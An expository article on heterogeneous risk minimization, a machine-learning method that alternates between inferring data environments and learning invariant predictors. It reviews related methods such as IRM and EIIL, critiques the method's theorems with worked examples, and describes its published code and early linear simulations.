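# Heterogeneous risk minimization: alternating between finding environments and learning invariant predictors

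## Learning from several environments, and the problem of missing labels (to 2020)

Heterogeneous risk minimization (HRM) is a machine-learning method for training predictors that keep working when the data change. It belongs to invariant learning, a family of methods that compare data from several sources and keep only the patterns that hold in all of them. Most of these methods need every data point to be labeled with its source. In *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) proposed an algorithm that does not need these labels. It sorts the pooled data into groups, trains a predictor that works the same way in every group, and then uses that predictor to sort the data again. Most of the ideas behind the method already existed by 2020.

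### Why ordinary training picks up unstable patterns

Ordinary supervised training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the training examples and adjusts the model to minimize the average loss, so the model can rely on any pattern that lowers the loss. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows are on green pasture and most of the camels are in desert, so a network can reach a low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. *Against All Likelihood* (2026), by Lopez-Paz, one of the four coauthors of the earlier paper, suggests that a model quickly learns the simple rule for the majority and memorizes the labels of the few beach cows in the training set. Training error then reaches zero even though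 the model still relies on the shortcut.

A regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows the same thing numerically. Let X₁ be Gaussian noise with variance σ², let Y be X₁ plus fresh noise of the same variance, and let X₂ be Y plus noise of variance 1. One dataset has σ² = 10 and another has σ² = 20. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing Y on both features gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in the first dataset and 0.95 in the second, and gives X₁ very little weight. ERM on an equal mix of the two datasets gives X₂ a weight of about 0.94. If someone later sets X₂ to one million, the ERM model predicts values of Y near 940,000, while the predictions of the regression on X₁ alone don't change.

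### Environments and the worst-case goal

The two datasets in this example are two environments. An environment is a source or condition under which part of the data arose, with its own joint distribution Pᵉ(X, Y) of inputs and target. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives sites, experimental regimes and time periods as typical cases. Write Rᵉ(f) for the expected loss of a predictor f in environment e. The goal of invariant learning is then to find the f that minimizes

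max over e of Rᵉ(f),

where e runs over all possible environments, including those that nobody has sampled yet.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), an established method, minimizes the largest loss over a set of distributions near the training distribution. A variant called group DRO minimizes the largest loss over labelled groups in the data. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, minimizing the worst loss over the training environments amounts to minimizing some weighted average of their losses, so a model trained this way on the regression above would still rely on X₂.

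Drawing conclusions about unseen environments requires an assumption that relates them to the seen ones. Liu and colleagues assume that there are invariant features Φ, computed from X, for which P(Y|Φ) is the same in every environment. They also assume that Y = f(Φ) + ε, where the noise ε is independent of X. The first assumption is common, and *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) treats it as the standard premise of invariant prediction. The rest of X makes up the variant features Ψ, whose relationship to Y may change from one environment to the next. In the regression, Φ is X₁ and Ψ is X₂.

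Taken literally, though, this assumption excludes that regression. The noise in Y changes size between the two datasets, so only the expected value of Y given X₁ stays fixed. X₂ also contains Y's noise, so the noise is not independent of X. Requiring that independence is the stronger restriction. Where it holds, f(Φ) is already the best possible prediction from all of X, and ERM with unlimited data and a flexible enough model would find it wherever the training data reach. ERM can still fail when the sample is small or the model is too simple to express f.

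### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues' own method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), needs only the weaker condition on expected values. It looks for a representation of the data on top of which one and the same classifier is optimal in every labelled environment. Solving that exactly means running one optimization inside another, so they replaced it with a penalty, in a version known as IRMv1:

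Σₑ [ Rᵉ(f) + λ · ( d/dw Rᵉ(w·f) at w = 1 )² ].

Here w is a dummy number that multiplies the model's output. If scaling the output slightly up or down would lower the loss in environment e, then f is not optimal there and the derivative is not zero. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy.

Their test case, Colored MNIST, became the standard one for this line of work. It turns images of handwritten digits into a two-class problem, with label 0 for digits 0 to 4 and label 1 for digits 5 to 9. A random quarter of the labels are then flipped, so the shape of the digit predicts the label at most 75% of the time. Finally, each image is coloured red or green. The colour matches the label (red for 1, green for 0) in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% at test time.

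In the pooled training data, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time, more often than shape does. But a model that uses only colour and sets its confidence to 85% is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. Its log-odds would need to be multiplied by about 0.8 in the first and 1.27 in the second, and IRM penalises both errors. In the experiment, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%, compared with 73.0% at test for a model given only grey images.

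Arjovsky and colleagues proved their guarantee only for linear data. With d inputs and a representation of rank r, it requires on the order of d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, or about seven for ten inputs and rank five. IRMv1 also did worse in later tests. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes versions of Colored MNIST in which colour is the invariant feature and the digit is not, and IRMv1 clearly fails on them.

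### The variance of the gradient as a penalty

HRM does not use the IRM penalty. It borrows another one, from work that Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, based on information theory. They sought the invariant features that tell most about the target, the "maximal invariant predictor", and arrived at this penalty on the model's parameters θ:

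trace( Varₑ( ∇θ Lᵉ(θ) ) ).

The formula takes the gradient of the loss in each environment, computes the variance of each parameter's entry across environments, and adds up these variances.

An example with one parameter and two environments shows how the penalty on gradient variance works. Suppose a model predicts Y as θX with squared loss, and X is scaled so that its mean square is 1 in both environments. If the best slope in environment e is bₑ, the gradient there is 2(θ − bₑ). For a variant feature with best slopes 0.8 and 0.4, ERM gives θ = 0.6, where the gradients are −0.4 and +0.4. Their average is zero, but their variance is 0.16. At θ = 0 the gradients are −1.6 and −0.8, and the variance is still 0.16, as it is for every other θ. Multiplying the feature by a gate m between 0 and 1 changes the penalty to 0.16m², which falls to zero at m = 0. An invariant feature with slope 0.6 in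 both environments has the same gradient in each, so its penalty is zero and minimizing the ordinary loss gives θ = 0.6.

With two features, minimizing the penalty alone can give the wrong weights. Koyama and Yamaguchi gave an example in which X₁ has variance 1, Y is X₁ plus noise, and X₂ is Y times a factor that depends on the environment, plus noise. The right weights are [1, 0], but the penalty is zero only at [2, 0]. Their method still finds the right weights because it evaluates the predictor after one more gradient step, and a step of size one half moves the weights from [2, 0] to [1, 0]. Liu and colleagues left out this step and put a gate on every feature, which corrects the weights as well as making the model sparse. Once the gate on X₂ closes, the penalty is zero for any weight on X₁, and minimizing the average loss sets that weight to 1.

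Koyama and Yamaguchi's version scored 62.0% on Colored MNIST in its worst environment, compared with 59.2% for IRM in their experiments. It needed the full dataset at every update because small batches add extra variance, which kept them from testing it on larger image collections.

### Where the labels go missing

Both penalties are sums or variances over environments e, so they require environment labels, which are often unavailable. Standard practice removes this information. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the original handwriting data behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and that the makers of the benchmark shuffled it together. Liu and colleagues consider large datasets merged from many sources with no record of which data came from which source. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) deals with cases where even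 the number of environments is unknown.

Even when records exist, it can be unclear which of them should define the environments. A medical image, for example, may come with a device number, a department and a hospital. Random subsets all follow the same distribution, so comparing them gives no information about invariance. Splitting on an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports results on two hand-made splits of a coloured MNIST with two colours per label. One split had four environments with a fixed colour for each label, and the other had two environments that mixed the colours 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than ERM on either. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still lists too few environments, and labels that do not expose the mechanism, among the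 reasons these methods fail.

### First attempts to guess the groups

*Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains* (Matsuura and Harada, 2019) replaces missing source labels with clusters, assuming that an image's style reflects its hidden source. At the start of each pass through the data, the method computes the mean and standard deviation of the feature maps in the network's lower layers, which are known to capture style, and uses them to group the images by k-means clustering. It then trains the network so that a second network cannot predict an image's group from its features. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, average accuracy was 74.38% with three inferred groups, 74.08% with the true source labels, and 72.25% with ordinary training on the pooled data.

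Matsuura and Harada redrew their groups during training, and accuracy was slightly lower, at 73.59%, when the first grouping was kept fixed. But the grouping ignores how features relate to the target. Two sets of photographs in the same style, one with cows mostly on grass and one with cows mostly on sand, would probably be put in one cluster. Having the same distribution in every group is also different from having a constant P(Y|Φ). In the regression at the beginning, the distribution of X₁ changes between environments, so a method of this kind would reject the one feature worth keeping.

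*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduces EIIL, which infers environments directly from the relation between the inputs and the target. EIIL starts from a reference model, usually an ordinary ERM model, and relies on that model being biased. It freezes the model and gives each training example i a probability qᵢ(e) of belonging to environment e. All the experiments use two environments. EIIL then adjusts these probabilities to maximize the frozen model's IRM penalty, which finds the environments in which the model looks least invariant. This reverses IRM, which keeps the environments fixed and adjusts the model. Finally, EIIL trains a new model from scratch on the inferred environments, with IRM or group DRO.

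If the reference model uses only colour, the worst split of Colored MNIST puts all images whose colour agrees with the label on one side and all the others on the other. These two groups differ far more than the official environments, where colour agrees with the label in 80% and 90% of images. This may explain why EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy while IRM with the official environment labels reached 65.5%, though the error bars overlap. ERM reached 13.8%. On Waterbirds, where land birds and water birds appear on matching or mismatched backgrounds, EIIL raised accuracy on the worst group from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true group labels.

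EIIL depends on the reference model relying on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues showed this by varying the share of wrong labels in Colored MNIST. Below 10%, shape predicts the training labels better than colour, so ERM learns shape, and EIIL fails because it builds its environments around shape instead of colour. A reference model hand-coded to use only colour worked at every noise level, but writing one requires knowing the spurious feature beforehand. On Waterbirds, they got better environments by stopping the reference model's training early, probably because networks learn backgrounds first.

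Others doubted that environments could be found from pooled data alone. In *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization*, Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020) built environments from metadata, prior knowledge and clustering for a task of answering questions about images. They found, as expected, that random splits brought no benefit. They argued that the joint distribution of inputs and labels is not enough to separate spurious from reliable correlations, so any gain must come from information that the practitioner adds. They cited an attempt by Creager and colleagues to discover environments automatically as a failure "even on toy data". The EIIL results above contradict that claim of failure but do not refute the argument, because EIIL also relies on added information, namely the assumption that whatever ERM learns first is spurious. This assumption fails in the low-noise experiment.

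EIIL also splits the data into environments only once, based on the faults of the first model. It doesn't use the better model from the last step to revise the split, even though that model should give a clearer idea of which features are variant. Liu and colleagues objected that the two stages, finding environments and learning an invariant model, are not optimized together. Creager and colleagues had tried alternating between them, but reported in a footnote that they saw no empirical benefit and that it was hard to ensure the invariances would apply to all the environments discovered along the way.

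## The 2021 argument for finding environments through variant features

Liu and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that alternating between finding environments and learning an invariant model should help. The training environments determine which features look invariant, and the useful environments are those that differ in how the variant features relate to the target. They concluded that an algorithm should look for environments by clustering on the variant features. They supported this with a chain of short theorems, some of which are false as stated or circular.

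### Invariance sets and the best predictor in them

Take any set of features S computed from X. S is invariant across a collection of environments if, for someone who already knows S, learning which environment a data point came from doesn't help to predict Y. The invariance set of a collection E contains every S that passes this test:

I(E) = { S : H(Y | S) = H(Y | S, E) }.

Here H is Shannon entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty about Y. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) turned this equation into a training method with two predictors. Both take S as input, but only one also takes the environment label. If that one predicts Y better, S is not invariant.

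The maximal invariant predictor is the member of the invariance set with the highest mutual information with Y, so it removes the most uncertainty about Y. According to Theorem 2.1, the invariant features Φ are the maximal invariant predictor across all possible environments, and the expected value of Y given Φ minimizes the worst-case loss.

The proof of the worst-case part pairs each environment with another that has the same joint distribution of Φ and Y, but in which the variant features Ψ are independent of both and therefore useless. In this second environment, a predictor that uses Ψ amounts to a random choice among predictors that use only Φ, and none of those beats the expected value of Y given Φ. Using Ψ therefore can't achieve a lower worst-case loss than predicting that expected value.

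Koyama and Yamaguchi had illustrated a similar condition with a photograph of a dog on grass. A photographer can reproduce the wind and the light in a studio and photograph the same dog in front of a green screen, where the background carries no information. The result depends on which environments count as possible. If every possible photograph shows the animal in its habitat, the background always helps, and the animal's appearance alone isn't the best predictor. If photographs can also be taken in complete darkness, even the animal's appearance isn't invariant.

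Liu and colleagues assume that the noise in Y is independent of all of X. This makes P(Y|X) the same in every environment, so X as a whole belongs to every invariance set and carries exactly as much information about Y as Φ does. No choice of environments could then exclude Ψ. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) required only that the noise be independent of the causal features. The rest of the argument needs this weaker condition, and the examples below use it.

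### How too few environments let variant features through

By Theorem 2.2, if the training environments are some of all the possible ones, their invariance set contains the invariance set of all of them. Any S that passes the invariance test in every environment also passes it in a smaller collection, but some sets pass only because the collection lacks an environment in which they would fail. Peters and colleagues had shown the same for linear models, where the collection of acceptable models shrinks as environments are added and grows when two environments are merged. In a simulation in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, the first feature alone and the pair of features are both invariant across two environments, but only the first feature alone remains invariant when a third environment is added.

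Liu and colleagues illustrated the theorem with photographs of cats and dogs. Each photograph has three features: the animal, the background (water or grass) and the photographer's signature (Irma or Eric). Say that the background "matches" the label when a cat is in water or a dog is on grass, and that the signature matches when Irma signs a cat or Eric signs a dog. The possible environments are then:

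| Environment | Background matches label | Signature matches label |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 100% | 100% |
| e₂ | 0% | 0% |
| e₃ | 100% | 0% |
| e₄ | 0% | 100% |
| e₅ (90% e₁, 10% e₂) | 90% | 90% |
| e₆ (90% e₃, 10% e₄) | 90% | 10% |

The training environments are e₅ and e₆. The signature's relationship to the label reverses between them, so comparing them shows that the signature is not invariant. The background matches the label 90% of the time in both, so it looks invariant. Liu and colleagues concluded that the invariance set contains both the animal and the background when the environments are e₅ and e₆, but only the animal when these are split into e₁ to e₄.

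The example doesn't work as printed because the animal always equals the label. Any set of features that includes the animal leaves no uncertainty about Y, so it passes the test in every environment, whatever else it contains. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues studied this situation in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) and called such features "fully informative". In their two-feature example, many classifiers that give some weight to the spurious feature make no errors in any training environment, and even infinitely many environments wouldn't rule them out.

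Adding label noise repairs the example only if the background follows the recorded label, as the color does in Colored MNIST. If annotators made random mistakes and the background followed the real animal, the background would add nothing to what the animal already reveals about the label, and the pair would still pass in every environment. Suppose, then, that the animal matches the label in 80% of photographs in every environment, that it is independent of the background and signature given the label, and that the table describes those two features.

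Now the pair of animal and background passes in e₅ and e₆ and is more informative than the animal alone. In both environments, the label is "dog" with probability 0.97 if the photograph shows a dog on grass and 0.31 if it shows a dog in water. The best predictor from this pair always predicts the label that matches the background, because the background matches the label more often than the animal does. It is right 90% of the time in training and never right in e₂ or e₄. A predictor that uses only the animal is right 80% of the time everywhere. Once e₁ to e₄ are separate, every set that includes the background or the signature fails, and the animal remains.

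In the repaired example, all three features together pass the definition's test in e₅ and e₆, although Liu and colleagues meant to exclude the signature. The background and signature always agree in e₅ and always disagree in e₆, so together they identify the environment, and an environment label adds no information. Any set of features that identifies the environment passes for the same reason. This does no harm here, because the signature doesn't improve prediction once the background is known.

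Peters and colleagues handled such ambiguity more cautiously, keeping only the features that appear in every accepted set. In e₅ and e₆, the animal alone and the background alone are both accepted, so their rule would select no features. Choosing the most informative set always yields a predictor, but it includes any useful variant feature whose variation is not apparent in the training environments.

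Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, proved a general version of this. If some function of Ψ helps to predict Y and has the same relationship to Y in every group, the optimal invariant predictor uses it and fails when that relationship changes. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that recovering the invariant features is statistically impossible when the environments are not diverse enough.

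### Which new environments help

The example gives a reason to look for finer environments inside the labeled ones, but not every split is useful. Theorem 2.3 was meant to identify the useless splits. According to the theorem, adding an environment to a collection leaves the invariance set unchanged if Y has the same relationship to the collection's maximal invariant predictor in the new environment as in the existing ones.

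A small example shows that this is false. Let Y = A + B + noise, where A, B and the noise are independent with variance 1, and B and the noise have mean 0. The example starts with two environments that differ only in the mean of A. The pair (A, B) is invariant, and it is the maximal invariant predictor. A alone is also invariant, because given A, the target is A plus a random amount with mean 0 and variance 2 in both environments. B alone is not invariant.

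If a new environment raises the mean of B by 3, the distribution of Y given A and B stays the same, so the theorem's condition holds. But the average of Y given A alone is now A + 3 instead of A. The set containing only A therefore drops out of the invariance set, which shrinks even though it still contains the maximal invariant predictor. The published proof does not account for this case because it asserts the claim that needed proving, that the new environment cannot exclude anything from the original set. Peters and colleagues had already pointed out that an incomplete set of direct causes may not give invariant predictions.

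A weaker statement is true, namely that the old maximal predictor stays in the invariance set, and stays maximal if every other invariant feature is a function of it. Koyama and Yamaguchi included this condition in their theorem about the maximal invariant predictor, but Liu and colleagues left it out. The weaker statement is enough to support the practical lesson that a new environment changes the answer only if it changes how Y relates to the features currently in use.

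The error matters more because of how Liu and colleagues defined their goal. They measured the heterogeneity of a collection of environments by how small its invariance set is, and aimed to generate environments that make the set as small as possible. The shift in B makes the set smaller without excluding any variant features. Such a shift is useful for other methods. Under the rule of Peters and colleagues, the first two environments identify only A, and adding the third identifies both A and B. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) requires, as one condition for identifying the right features, that leaving out a true invariant predictor breaks invariance. But HRM already gave the right answer with the first two environments.

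### The heterogeneity assumption

To generate useful environments, Liu and colleagues added a heterogeneity assumption, that P(Y|Ψ) can change arbitrarily between environments. They obtained Ψ from the functional representation lemma, a result in information theory that lets them write X as a function of Φ and a second variable Ψ. The follow-up paper, *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021), states explicitly that Ψ is independent of Φ. If the noise is also independent of all of X, as they assumed, then Y is independent of Ψ and Ψ can't predict Y, so the assumptions conflict unless the noise condition is weaker.

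Liu and colleagues concluded from the heterogeneity assumption and Theorem 2.3 that the way to exclude variant features is to generate environments in which P(Y|Ψ) varies. An example from Chang and colleagues shows that this isn't sufficient. Let X₁ be a fair coin flip, let Y match X₁ with probability 0.9, and let X₂ match Y with probability 0.9. In a second environment, X₁ equals 1 with probability 0.6, and nothing else changes. X₂ alone is not invariant, because the probability that Y = 1 when X₂ = 1 rises from 0.9 to about 0.926, and the probability that Y = 0 when X₂ = 0 falls from 0.9 to about 0.867.

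However, X₁ and X₂ together are still invariant, because the change affects only how often each value of X₁ occurs. They are also more informative than X₁ alone, since Y equals 1 with probability 0.988 when both equal 1. The maximal invariant predictor for these two environments therefore still uses the variant feature. Excluding it requires environments that differ in P(Y|Φ,Ψ), for example because X₂ matches Y less often in one of them.

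### The circular dependency and the claimed feedback

Even with the right kind of variation in the data, an algorithm faces a circular problem. It needs the variant features Ψ to find environments in which they behave differently, but it needs environments to identify Ψ. Liu and colleagues proposed starting with a rough estimate of Ψ and alternating. Clustering on the current Ψ gives learned environments, an invariant model trained on these gives a better Φ, and whatever is not in Φ becomes the new Ψ. They claimed that finding environments and learning invariant features improve each other.

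Theorem 4.2 is their main support for the claim. It compares two environments using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how much worse the best model from environment j predicts in environment i than environment i's own best model. Write H_i for the loss of environment i's own model and H_c for the loss of environment j's model on data from environment i, both measured as average negative log-probability. The divergence is then

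- D(Ψ) = H_c(Y|Ψ) − H_i(Y|Ψ), when the models use only Ψ, and
- D(X) = H_c(Y|Φ,Ψ) − H_i(Y|Φ,Ψ), when they use all of X.

According to the theorem, D(Ψ) is at least as large as D(X). The environments are therefore at least as far apart when the algorithm uses only the variant features, which should make them easier to separate by clustering.

Subtracting one line from the other gives

D(Ψ) − D(X) = [H_c(Y|Ψ) − H_c(Y|Φ,Ψ)] − [H_i(Y|Ψ) − H_i(Y|Φ,Ψ)].

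The first bracket is how much Φ helps a model brought in from environment j, which Liu and colleagues call the cross mutual information. The second is how much Φ helps environment i's own model, which is the ordinary mutual information between Y and Φ given Ψ. They assume (Assumption 4.1) that the first is at least as large as the second. The theorem is a rearrangement of this assumption, so it gives no independent reason to expect clustering on Ψ to work better.

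The assumption is plausible in some cases. If we keep only the animal and the signature from the repaired example, the divergence between e₅ and e₆ is 1.76 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms) with the signature alone and 1.26 with both features. More generally, the inequality holds whenever P(Φ|Ψ,Y) is the same in both environments. The difference between its two sides then equals the divergence between the environments' versions of P(Φ|Ψ), which can't be negative.

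The argument can fail when a variant feature matters only in combination with an invariant one. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, the label matches the animal 80% of the time, and a reviewer ticks the labels that look correct. At one site the reviewer judges 90% of the labels correctly, and at another the ticks are random. A tick alone doesn't help predict whether the label is "cat" or "dog" at either site, so D(Ψ) is zero. When the animal is also known, the tick helps predict the label at the first site but not at the second, and D(X) is about 0.25 nats. Clustering on the variant feature alone would miss this difference.

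The original noise assumption would make the theorem trivially true. If P(Y|X) is the same in every environment, D(X) is zero, and D(Ψ) can't be negative. But HRM first clusters on all of X, because it hasn't yet identified the variant features. Under that assumption, and with sufficiently flexible models, this first clustering would find no differences between environments.

Even where the inequality holds, it compares only perfect knowledge of Ψ with no knowledge of it. It doesn't show that a partly correct Ψ gives better environments than the previous guess, or that the clusters will correspond to the true sources. The underlying expectation is that variant features differ more between clusters than invariant ones do. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, described this as an inductive bias that may not always hold. In their follow-up paper, Liu and colleagues nevertheless reuse the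 theorem as a lemma, "under reasonable assumption", in their argument for feedback.

Clustering can also make invariant features look variant. The clusters depend on Y as well as Ψ, so they may contain different shares of each label. Suppose "dog" makes up 70% of the labels in one cluster and 30% in the other, and the animal in the photograph still matches the label 80% of the time for each label. A photograph of a dog then has the label "dog" with probability 0.90 in the first cluster and 0.63 in the second, so the animal no longer looks invariant. Chen and colleagues made equal label shares a necessary condition for methods of this kind, and noted that HRM's clusters don't meet it. For the same reason, Peters and colleagues had allowed splitting data into artificial environments only when the split doesn't depend on Y or anything Y influences.

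### What Theorem 4.3 proves

The last theorem concerns the complete loop and has two parts. The first is that if the environments already have the same invariance set as all possible environments, the prediction step finds the maximal invariant predictor. The proof relies on Φ minimizing both the average loss and the penalty on gradient variance, which it does when the noise is independent of all of X. Under the weaker condition, variant features can lower the average loss, so the result also depends on giving the penalty enough weight.

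The second part of the argument assumes the correct Φ, and therefore the correct Ψ. If the pooled data contain every possible environment, some split minimizes the clustering objective and has the right invariance set. This condition is strong for a method meant to handle environments that nobody has sampled. The conclusion is also weak, because other splits may fit equally well. Suppose the background matches the label in 90% of the pooled photographs. They could come from a large group where it always matches and a smaller one where it never does, from two equal groups where it matches in 80% and 100% of photographs, or from two groups where it matches in 90%. With two possible labels, all three splits reproduce the pooled relationship between background and label exactly, but the last would not show that this relationship varies. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues draw the stronger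 conclusion that the learned environments have the right invariance set, but their proof shows only that the true mixture fits at least as well as any other.

Together, the two parts mean that each step can give the right answer if the other step already has. They don't show that the loop reaches those answers from its starting point, and Liu acknowledged in notes published with the code that another iteration sometimes makes the results worse.

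A wrong answer can sustain itself in the same way. Suppose the algorithm mistakenly treats the animal as variant and the background as invariant. Clustering on how the animal relates to the label can then put the photographs where the animal matches the label in one group and the rest in another. The animal's relationship to the label reverses between these groups, while the background matches the label 90% of the time in both. The prediction step would keep the background and reject the animal, and the next clustering would start from the same mistake.

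## The 2021 algorithm and its first results

The first version of HRM works on tables in which every column belongs either to the invariant features Φ or to the variant features Ψ. It records its current guess about which columns are invariant as a mask M, which has one number between 0 and 1 for each column. Multiplying each column by its number gives Φ, and multiplying it by one minus that number gives Ψ. In the cat and dog photograph example, the columns are the animal, the background and the signature, and the correct mask is [1, 0, 0].

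HRM starts by treating all of X as Ψ and then alternates between two steps. The clustering step sorts the data into K environments, where the user chooses K. The prediction step trains a model on these environments and learns a new mask, which determines Ψ for the next round.

### The clustering step

Most clustering methods group points that lie close together. HRM groups points for which the same regression predicts Y from Ψ. Each cluster j has its own regression fⱼ and treats Y as Gaussian around the prediction fⱼ(Ψ), with standard deviation σ:

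hⱼ(Ψ, Y) = exp( −(Y − fⱼ(Ψ))² / 2σ² ) / (σ√(2π)).

Each cluster also has a weight qⱼ, its share of the data. HRM looks for the regressions and weights that make the observed data most likely, which means minimizing

−(1/N) Σᵢ log Σⱼ qⱼ hⱼ(ψᵢ, yᵢ).

Fitting the regressions requires knowing which points belong together, and finding that out requires the regressions. Liu and colleagues deal with this by using expectation-maximization (EM), a standard algorithm that alternates between the two. The expectation half keeps the regressions and weights fixed and computes the probability that each point belongs to each cluster:

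P(j | ψ, y) = qⱼ hⱼ(ψ, y) / Σₗ qₗ hₗ(ψ, y).

The maximization step refits each cluster's regression, counting each point in proportion to its probability of belonging to that cluster, and sets the cluster's weight to the average of these probabilities. After the last round, HRM assigns each point to an environment according to its probabilities.

For example, suppose there is one variant feature and two clusters. The majority cluster has the line y = ψ and weight 0.95, and the minority cluster has the line y = −ψ and weight 0.05. Take the point ψ = 1, y = −0.8. The majority line predicts 1 and misses by 1.8, while the minority line predicts −1 and misses by only 0.2. With σ = 1, and leaving out the factor that both clusters share, the two terms are

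- majority: 0.95 × exp(−1.8²/2) = 0.95 × 0.198 = 0.188
- minority: 0.05 × exp(−0.2²/2) = 0.05 × 0.980 = 0.049

The point therefore belongs to the majority cluster with probability 0.188/0.237, or about 0.79, even though that cluster's line fits the point much worse. With σ = 0.5, the terms are 0.0015 and 0.046, and this probability falls to about 0.03. The two clusters are equally likely when σ is about 0.74.

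HRM minimizes only over the regressions and the weights, so the user has to set σ. If σ is too large, HRM merges a small environment into a big one. Some points also carry no information about their source. For example, a point with ψ = 0 is equally far from both lines, so HRM assigns it to the majority cluster with probability 0.95 whatever the value of σ.

### The prediction step and its soft gates

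The prediction step treats the learned environments as if they were real ones. It has to choose columns and fit a model to them at the same time. A mask of zeros and ones would be the natural choice, but gradient descent needs quantities that it can change gradually. Liu and colleagues therefore use soft gates from *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018), by Yamada and colleagues. The gate on column i is

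mᵢ = max(0, min(1, μᵢ + ε)),

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, drawn afresh during training. The algorithm learns μᵢ. If μᵢ is well below 0, the gate is almost always closed, and if it is well above 1, the gate is almost always fully open. The probability that the gate is at least partly open is CDF(μᵢ/s), where CDF is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With s = 0.1, it is 0.84 for μᵢ = 0.1 and 0.16 for μᵢ = −0.1. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of open gates, which gradient descent can reduce.

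The lasso, a common method for dropping columns from a regression, also shrinks the coefficients of the columns it keeps. Penalizing the number of open gates avoids this shrinkage. Yamada and colleagues chose Gaussian noise because gates with heavier-tailed noise selected different columns between runs. After training, they remove the noise and fix each gate at μᵢ, clipped to between 0 and 1. *GRAFT* (2026), a method for survival analysis, uses these gates. It applies the same random mask to every person in a batch so that the gates reflect a column's importance for the whole population.

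HRM's complete objective for the prediction step is to minimize, over the model's parameters θ and the gate parameters μ,

averageₑ [ Rᵉ(θ, μ) ] + α Σᵢ CDF(μᵢ/s) + λ · trace( Varₑ( ∇θ Rᵉ ) ).

The first term is the loss, averaged over the environments and the random gates. The second is the sparsity term, and the third is Koyama and Yamaguchi's penalty on gradient variance. The constants α and λ weight the last two. For linear models, Liu and colleagues multiply each parameter's gradient variance by its gate, so closing a gate removes the corresponding column from the penalty.

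Soft gates let a model lower the penalty while still using a variant feature. In the one-parameter example in the first section, the penalty with a gate m was 0.16m², whatever the weight on the variant feature. A model could halve the gate and double the weight from 0.6 to 1.2, which would keep the same predictions and cut the penalty to a quarter. The noise limits how far this can go, because a larger weight amplifies it. With s = 0.1, a gate of 0.1 and a weight of 6, the noise adds about 0.27 to the squared error, which is most of the 0.36 that the feature removes. At a gate of one half it adds only about 0.014, so a variant feature can stay in the model with a half-open gate if λ is too small.

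### Differences in the published code

The code that Liu published for one of the simulations differs from this description in ways that affect how to read the results. Its clustering step has no σ or cluster weights and assigns each point to the regression with the smallest absolute error, so the point in the example above would always go to the minority. The clustering stops once 250 or fewer of the 2,000 points change groups in a round, although the smaller of the two sources contributes only 100 points.

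When clustering again, the code adds a lasso penalty on each column's coefficient, in proportion to the probability that the column's gate is open, instead of removing the invariant columns first. For ten independent columns with variance 1, this penalty lowers a coefficient by at most 0.05. The true coefficients of the invariant columns in the simulation range from 0.5 to 1.5, so these columns probably remain in the clustering with somewhat smaller coefficients. The theoretical argument for clustering on Ψ alone therefore applies only loosely to this code.

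The code also uses a different sparsity term, which penalizes the squared difference between the expected number of open gates and a target number. Liu suggests setting the target to the total number of columns when the number of invariant ones is unknown. The term then pushes gates open, and the gradient-variance penalty is mainly what closes them. After five iterations, the code keeps every column whose gate is open with probability above 0.20 and fits an ordinary least-squares regression to the pooled data using only those columns. In this simulation, HRM therefore selects the columns, and the regression makes the final predictions.

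Liu also warns that the best weight for the gradient-variance penalty ranges from 0.1 to 1,000 depending on the task and needs careful tuning. Tuning is difficult because validation data from the same mixture as the training data contain the same spurious correlation, so models that use it score better in validation.

### Simulations with selection bias

The experiments in the 2021 paper are early results with linear models. In the first simulation, Y is a linear function of the invariant features, plus the product of three of them, plus noise. The variant features start out unrelated to Y. The experimenters then create a correlation by choosing which points to keep. Write f(Φ) for Y without its noise, and V for the variant feature that they use for this selection. They keep each point with probability

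|r|^( −5 · |f(Φ) − sign(r)·V| ).

With r = 1.9, a point has a 53% chance of staying in the data if f(Φ) and V differ by 0.2, but only a 4% chance if they differ by 1, so V is usually close to f(Φ) in the remaining data. With a negative r, points are more likely to stay if V is close to −f(Φ). The main training set has 2,000 points, 95% with r = 1.9 and 5% with r = −1.1. The correlation is weak at r = −1.1, since a point where V differs from −f(Φ) by 1 still has a 62% chance of staying.

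The selection depends only on the features, so P(Y|X) is the same in every environment. V wouldn't improve the predictions of a model that could express the product of the three features. A linear model can't express it, and V helps make up for the missing term as long as the correlation lasts. The simulation therefore tests a model that is too simple, which is one of the two cases in which ERM can fail under Liu and colleagues' assumptions.

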